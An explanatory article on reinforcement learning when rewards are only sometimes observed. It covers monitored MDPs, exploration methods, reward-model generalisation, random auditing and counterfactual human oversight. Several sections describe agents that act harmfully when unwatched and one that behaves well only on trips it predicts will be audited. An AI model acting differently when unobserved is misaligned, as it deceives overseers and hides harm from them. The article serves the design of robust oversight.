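A chatbot user who leaves without rating an answer may still have liked or disliked it. Reinforcement learning researchers model this formally as a problem in which every action earns a score but the agent sees only some of the scores. The model lets them work out exactly what an agent will do under each way of filling in the missing scores.

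In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its aim is to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, usually counting later ones for slightly less. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves that estimate towards

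$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. This calculation needs a number for $r$. If the reward is missing, the agent has to skip the update or put something in its place.

### A reward that exists but may stay hidden

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that does chores for an owner who is sometimes out. Spilled water is equally bad whether or not the owner is there to complain. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards, and adds a second process, the monitor, which determines what the agent sees of the rewards.

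| Part of the model | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment state and action | Where the robot is; what it does there |
| Environment reward, $r^e$ | How good or bad the result is for the owner |
| Monitor state | Whether the owner is at home |
| Monitor action | Asking the owner to watch |
| Monitor reward, $r^m$ | The cost of bothering the owner |
| What the agent sees, $\hat r^e$ | The true reward, or the symbol $\bot$ for "unobserved" |

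The agent has to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\,(r^e_t + r^m_t)$$

although it sees $\hat r^e$ instead of $r^e$. Hidden rewards count in full, so avoiding the owner doesn't make a spill any less costly.

This differs from sparse reward, where most rewards are zero. In a game of chess that gives a reward only at the end, the zeros along the way are the actual rewards, but when the agent sees $\bot$, the actual reward could be any number.

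A simpler model is active reinforcement learning, in which the agent can always see the reward for its latest action in exchange for a fixed deduction from its score. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) shows that this deduction greatly increases the reward lost while learning. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options for $n$ rounds, and their average rewards differ by $\Delta$. Telling them apart takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations. With a deduction of $c$ for each, the agent loses $c/\Delta^2$, while settling on the worse option loses $n\Delta$. The hardest case is when these losses are equal, at about $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$. Without the deduction, the agent loses only $\Delta$ each time it tries the worse option, and the same reasoning gives a loss of about $\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, over a million rounds the agent would lose 10,000 points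 with a deduction of 1, compared with 1,000 without it.

When an agent is penalized each time it asks to see its reward, its best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If it doesn't ask in a round, it learns nothing and has less time left to use anything it might learn later. This assumes that the rewards never change. If the owner's wishes changed after the agent stopped asking, it would not find out.

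The monitored model also covers cases where requests fail, where owners are present only some of the time, and where the agent must go somewhere and press a button to turn on monitoring.

### What to put in place of a missing score

Suppose a robot has to carry a bucket of water across a house. It can go slowly through the kitchen, where the owner is watching and deducts 0.1 for the delay, or take a shortcut through the study, where nobody is watching. In the study, the water will ruin a carpet, for a true reward of −10.

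| How the agent fills the gap | Kitchen, watched | Study, unwatched | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts "unobserved" as zero | −0.1 | 0 | Study |
| Assumes the worst possible reward | −0.1 | −10 | Kitchen |
| Uses the score it got when the owner was in the study | −0.1 | −10 | Kitchen |

The last two methods lead to the same choice here, but they would differ if the short cut were harmless and truly earned +1. An agent that had once taken it while the owner was watching would take it again, while one that assumed the worst would still go through the kitchen.

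Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling unobserved rewards in a grid of nine squares. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, some squares carried a penalty of 10, and each step the agent was watched subtracted 0.2. An agent that counted unobserved rewards as zero walked over the penalty squares unwatched, then asked to be watched as it reached the goal. This made sense under its assumption, because unobserved penalties and rewards both counted as zero, while the observed goal reward was worth 0.8 after the deduction for being watched.

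Skipping the update on unwatched steps also failed, although it looks safer. An agent trained this way learned only from watched steps, so it accepted the penalty for being watched all the time. In a version with a monitoring button, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off.

The method that worked in every version was a reward model, here a table of the average reward the agent had seen for each action in each square. When a reward was missing, the agent used the average from the table. The table did not record whether the agent was monitored, so a penalty seen once under monitoring also counted without it. In statistical terms, the method assumes that rewards are missing at random given the square and the action.

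Parisi and colleagues proved that this method finds the best behaviour if the agent can keep reaching every situation, each reward is sometimes visible, and the rewards the agent sees are true. When some rewards never appear, the problem may be "unsolvable", meaning no behaviour is best under every set of rewards consistent with what the agent can see. If no reward ever appears, the problem is "hopeless", because any behaviour might be the best.

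### Exploring so that rewards become visible

A reward model is useful only once the agent has seen enough rewards, and the usual ways of exploring may not reveal enough of them. Many algorithms explore optimistically, assuming that anything untried is excellent until experience shows otherwise. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) explain how this fails in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent takes the nearby coin, sees no reward and still assumes the coin is excellent. It has no reason to accept the penalty or walk further, so it never learns that the other coin is better.

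Their alternative, directed exploration, chooses where to explore without using rewards at all. At each step $t$, the agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often, including the monitor's states and actions. If it has tried that combination $N$ times, it calculates

$$\beta_t = \frac{\log t}{N}$$

If $\beta_t$ is above a set threshold, the agent heads for that combination. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, the rule would require at least ten tries of each combination after 10,000 steps but only 14 after a million, so exploration takes up less and less of the agent's time.

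The agent learns to reach its target by training a separate set of estimates with an artificial reward of 1 for getting there. It can always observe that reward, so this training works even when the environment's reward is hidden. The agent eventually presses the button simply because it has rarely done so.

The researchers compared this method with five others in small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor, repeating each test 100 times. Only their method found the best behaviour in the large majority of runs across all the worlds and monitors. The others did much worse even under the mildest monitor, which hid half of the non-zero rewards at random. Zero rewards were always visible in that test, so any hidden reward had to be non-zero, but the learners didn't use this information.

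### Rewards that the agent will never see

Trying everything repeatedly is wasteful if the agent will never see some rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which the agent eventually stops seeking such rewards. The method is model-based, meaning the agent estimates how its actions change the environment and the monitor, and plans with those estimates.

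The agent first estimates an action's reward optimistically. It adds a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ to the average reward it has seen for the action, where $N$ is the number of times it has seen that reward. If the reward never appears, $N$ stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks, so the agent would keep trying the action forever. To prevent this, the agent assigns the lowest possible reward to any action it has never seen scored.

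This creates the opposite problem, because the agent then avoids actions whose rewards it could have seen with more effort. To prevent that, it spends some episodes only on looking for unseen rewards. If it has tried an action $n$ times without seeing the reward, it takes the chance of seeing it next time to be at most

$$1 - e^{-b/n}$$

where $b$ sets how cautious it is about giving up. With $b = 3$, this limit is 26% after ten failed tries and 3% after 100. The agent therefore gradually loses interest in that action. These searching episodes also become rarer as training goes on.

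The method learns the behaviour that would be best if every reward that never appears were as bad as possible. In one test, the agent had to reach a treasure chest worth 1 while avoiding a snake worth −10 and some squares whose rewards it could never see. It learned to do this even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time it was on. When the researchers told it how that monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps. Across 48 benchmark worlds, the method beat directed exploration in 43 and matched it in the other five.

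The treasure test favoured pessimism because the hidden squares were worth −10. If one of them had held a better treasure, a pessimistic agent would have missed it. Directed exploration failed there partly because its reward model started with random guesses. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually learn to avoid the hidden squares if the model started with pessimistic guesses.

They also proved a limit on how many steps the agent spends behaving noticeably worse than it could. The limit grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the lowest chance of seeing a reward, among the rewards that can be seen at all. Showing rewards 1% of the time instead of 10% raises the limit tenfold. In a simpler setting, they showed that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

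### From watched rooms to unwatched ones

A table of past rewards has no entry for a situation the agent has never encountered. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026, first released in 2025) replaced the table with a neural network that can estimate rewards in new situations from similar ones. Their agent waters eight plants in a room of 100 squares, with a reward of +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for wetting the floor. The room has more than $10^{21}$ possible states, too many for a table.

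In one test, the agent saw rewards only in the left half of the room. By the formal definition, this task is unsolvable, because the agent's observations don't rule out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. The agent still watered plants properly on both sides because its network generalized correctly, treating a plant's need for water as dependent on its appearance rather than its location.

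The researchers then added cacti, which lose a point when watered, but only in the unwatched half. The agent watered them about as often as the ordinary plants there, although they looked different to it. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this over-generalisation and measure it by comparing the reward model's errors:

$$\frac{\text{average squared error where rewards are hidden}}{\text{average squared error where rewards are visible}}$$

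The ratio was 1.004 in the room without cacti and more than two billion in the room with them. The second figure is so large mainly because the model was almost perfect in the watched half. Even if the model misjudged every hidden reward by two points, the difference between +1 and −1, its average squared error in the watched half would have to be only about two billionths to produce that ratio. A developer who tested the model only on visible rewards would conclude it was excellent.

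### What caution costs

As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants but may differ for new ones. The training method repeatedly draws ten models and improves the agent's behaviour according to the average of the few that predict the lowest reward for it.

Suppose seven of the ten models predict +1 for watering a strange plant and three predict −1. The average of all ten is +0.4, so an ordinary agent waters it. The average of the lowest five is −0.2, so a cautious agent does not. If the split among the models matches the true odds, the cautious agent forgoes an average of 0.4 points per plant.

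In the test, the agent saw rewards for ordinary plants and cacti in the watched half and met new kinds of plant in the unwatched half. The table shows the average number of times per episode that it watered each kind.

| Plant | One reward model | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, watched half | 3.28 | 4.26 | 4.23 |
| Ordinary, unwatched half | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.79 |
| New, with only the feature that sets plants apart from cacti | 4.01 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
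| New, with the features of both plants and cacti | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The cautious agents watered the most tempting new plant about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants more than before. The agents almost never watered the other three kinds of new plant.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution. The researchers suggest that the extra watering of ordinary plants may come from combining many models, which usually gives better predictions than using one. A policy that averaged all ten models would have been a useful control, but the main results don't include one.

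Watering new plants less is also an improvement only if water harms them. If the tempting new plant had needed water and each watering had earned a point, the most cautious agent would have missed about 3.2 points an episode. This kind of caution also depends on the models disagreeing. In the earlier test, the agent had never seen a plant it should not water, so all 500 models might have been equally wrong about cacti. The researchers tested the cautious policies only after letting the agent see cacti in the watched half.

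All these experiments used simulated worlds in which a program set the rewards. None included a person who gets tired, changes their mind or gives a false score.

### Letting a coin decide which actions to score

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by controlling which actions people review. If they choose by coin flip, independently of the action, the missing scores are missing completely at random, so the analysis doesn't need to model why they are missing. Statistical offices use the same principle when they follow up a random subsample, and here too it works only if the reviewers answer.

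Suppose an agent takes $N$ actions and people score a random share $q$ of them. If the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the reviewed ones is correct apart from sampling error, and its variance is about

$$\frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

This is the square of Meng's survey formula, with the tiny correlation that chance alone produces. Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10% are ordinary mistakes and five are disasters.

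| Audit rate | Actions reviewed | Margin of error for the 10% mistake rate | Chance of missing all five disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.6 points | 59% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.9 points | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5.9 points | 99.5% |

A thousand reviews measure the mistake rate quite well but will probably not include a disaster. At an audit rate of 1%, each reviewed action represents 100 actions, so if one disaster does turn up, the developer will estimate 100 disasters instead of five. The estimate is right on average, but in any single audit it is either zero or far too high. Finding no disasters in 1,000 reviews is consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%, or 300 disasters in 100,000 actions.

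The coin can have different odds for different actions. Suppose a filter marks 2,000 of the actions as risky, including four of the five disasters. If people review half of those and 1% of the rest, they review about 1,980 actions and have only a 6% chance of missing every disaster. The missing scores remain ignorable as long as the developer records each action's odds of review and weights the scores accordingly. However, a disaster the filter doesn't mark is still likely to go unseen.

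Random auditing also makes it less harmful to count missing scores as zero. In the bucket example, with a 10% chance of review on either route, the careful route averages −0.01 and the harmful one −1. The careful route still scores better because review shrinks both averages by the same factor. The order can change if the agent also receives a penalty that doesn't depend on review. Suppose the careful route loses 0.2 points per trip for electricity, and people review 1% of trips. The careful route now averages −0.201 and the harmful one −0.1. Dividing each reviewed score by the audit rate restores the right order, but makes the rewards much noisier.

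None of this holds if the agent can predict which trips will be audited. An agent that takes the careful route only when it will be audited, and the harmful one otherwise, will average −0.1 per audited trip. With a 10% audit rate, its true average across all trips is −9.01. The scores are then missing not at random, and more audits of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

An agent that counts hidden rewards in full gains nothing by behaving differently when it is unwatched. In the monitored worlds, the good methods work even though the agent always knows whether it is being watched, because their reward models don't take this into account. An agent trained only on the scores it sees doesn't have that protection. A developer who isn't sure which kind of agent they have should choose what to review after the agent has acted, and avoid patterns such as reviewing only during office hours.

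### Consulting a person very rarely

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from people's choices between clips, had earlier proposed a similar role for people. His essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, on Arbital, starts with three familiar arrangements, in which a system acts alone, follows a person's orders, or acts while a person watches and can intervene. He adds a fourth, in which the system has a very small probability of consulting a person each time it is about to act. The rest of the time, it does what it predicts the person would have said.

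Some actions go unscored because human time is expensive and human answers are slow. A system that makes 50,000 decisions a day and consults someone about 0.2% of them needs only 100 answers a day. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano to study the idea.

Consulting people on randomly chosen decisions gives the system an unbiased sample from which to learn what they would say. Unlike a later audit, it also lets them stop a bad action, but only among the few decisions they see. Each of those decisions has to wait for an answer, and stopping to wait can itself be dangerous, as Waymo's cars showed. The safety of all the other decisions depends on how well the system predicts people's judgements, and it may predict badly in rare situations that the sample hardly covers.

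Christiano called the corresponding training problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees rewards for only some of its experience but has to do well on all of it. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment.

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers robots that receive rewards in some settings but not in others, because the rewards may depend on things that are hard to measure, such as a user's emotional state. The settings with rewards are not chosen at random, so a robot's success depends on how closely the unscored settings resemble the scored ones.
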